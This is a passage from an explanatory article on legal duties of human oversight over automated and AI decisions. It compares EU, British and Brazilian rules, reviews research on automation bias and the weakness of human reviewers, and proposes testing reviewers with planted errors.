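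Other systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that installed a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to comply with either article.

The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It also weakened an existing duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

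The act also covers only AI. Its introductory text excludes software that just carries out rules written by people, so the act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging program or the Post Office's accounting system.

### When software may decide alone

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person solely by automated means, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

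Britain had almost the same rule until 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took effect. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

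Brazil's 2018 data protection law gave people the right to have a person review a fully automated decision that affected their interests. A 2019 amendment removed the requirement that the reviewer be a person, and the president vetoed an attempt to restore it, partly because of the burden on start-ups.

| | Starting point for significant automated decisions | Who must review a contested decision |
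|---|---|---|
| EU | Prohibited, with exceptions | A person |
| Britain since February 2026 | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | A person |
| Brazil after the 2019 amendment | Allowed | The law does not specify |

The EU may also loosen its rule. The European Commission proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, which the digital rights network EDRi (2026) opposes. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft from the member states dropped the change. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, governments agreed on their overall position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 22 therefore remains in place for now.

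Safeguards that depend on a complaint protect only people who complain. In Robodebt's pilots, only about 40% of people had contacted the department. If 40% of the people affected by 1,000 wrong decisions ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they review, 680 wrong decisions stand. A prohibition protects people who never complain, but it blocks automated decisions that are faster and more accurate than the human decisions they would replace.

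An organisation can also avoid rules about "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In Britain, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The act does not define that phrase, but it allows ministers to specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

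The British test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision arguably would not count if an officer had half a second to object.

### Do these duties work?

In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green published a study of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies have two serious flaws. They rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably. They can also make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of showing that the algorithm works.

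Johann Laux, who studies oversight law at Oxford, says in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that studies find people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If the human is ineffective, that trust is misplaced, and a legal duty to provide oversight could make the public less cautious without making the system safer.

Some of the AI Act's requirements resemble remedies with a poor record. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but Skitka found that teaching students about the errors this bias causes reduced only one of the two kinds. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address other causes of the bias, such as the system's design and the setting in which people use it. Article 14's requirement would also be hard to enforce, since a regulator cannot easily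 observe whether someone is "aware".

Better information does not always help. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. When a model gave wrong advice with a simple explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate. The explanation probably made the bad advice more convincing.

Giving overseers the authority to correct errors can also be ineffective, because they may not want to use it. In a study by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending took part in experiments, some of them with AI recommendations. The researchers built one system to reduce bias and another without that aim. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

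Another danger is that the operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if the operator had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Laux recalls that people first blamed the pilots for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, although an automated system had kept pushing the aircraft's nose down.

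The Tempe crash is a less clear case because it was reasonable to blame the operator, who had been watching television. Accident investigators also blamed Uber, but prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A law that requires a named overseer could lead to more cases in which only the overseer is punished, unless it also holds the organisation responsible. Passi and Singh recommend that companies using AI agents have a right to audit the relevant records after an incident, and that they assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to do it.

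Oversight duties can still help despite these criticisms. Green's evidence is strongest for tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where people have little basis for correcting an algorithm. People do better when they know the subject well or can check the answer independently. A duty can also help the person affected. To help a Robodebt victim, an official would have needed the authority to cancel the debt and the willingness to look at the payslips, but not an understanding of the software.

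Green proposes that a government agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before the agency could go ahead. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, but it could delay good systems while officials continue to make worse decisions by hand. A fair test would hold the existing manual process to the same standard.

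The EDPS similarly treats oversight as one safeguard among several and recommends designing it on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. It presents six principles that Laux based on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's concept of "institutionalised distrust". They include rotating the people who hold oversight roles, sharing decisions among several people, allowing court challenges and publishing test results.

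There is still no settled way to run those tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines the choice between simple checklists and experiments with real overseers. In Laux's example, an employer who hands an overseer two sheets of instructions can tick a box for having instructed them, but only a test would show whether the overseer can use the instructions. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy before anyone trusts it, but accepts that this is slow and expensive.

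The review time needed to measure a catch rate depends heavily on the test's design. In a separate experiment where only 1% of cases are wrong, reviewers would have to read 10,000 cases to see 100 errors. At ten minutes each, that takes about 1,667 hours. The agency that planted 20 errors a day among its ordinary referrals would get the same 100 results with about 17 hours of extra review, plus the time spent preparing the errors. It could do this during a limited trial, before relying on its reviewers for every case.

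A regulator could then require a minimum catch rate instead of only requiring that a person be present. Organisations would have an incentive to plant easy errors, so someone independent would have to choose which errors to plant. The European study of hiring and lending also suggests including errors that benefit the organisation, such as an unjustified loan refusal that spares a bank some risk, because employees may be least willing to correct those.
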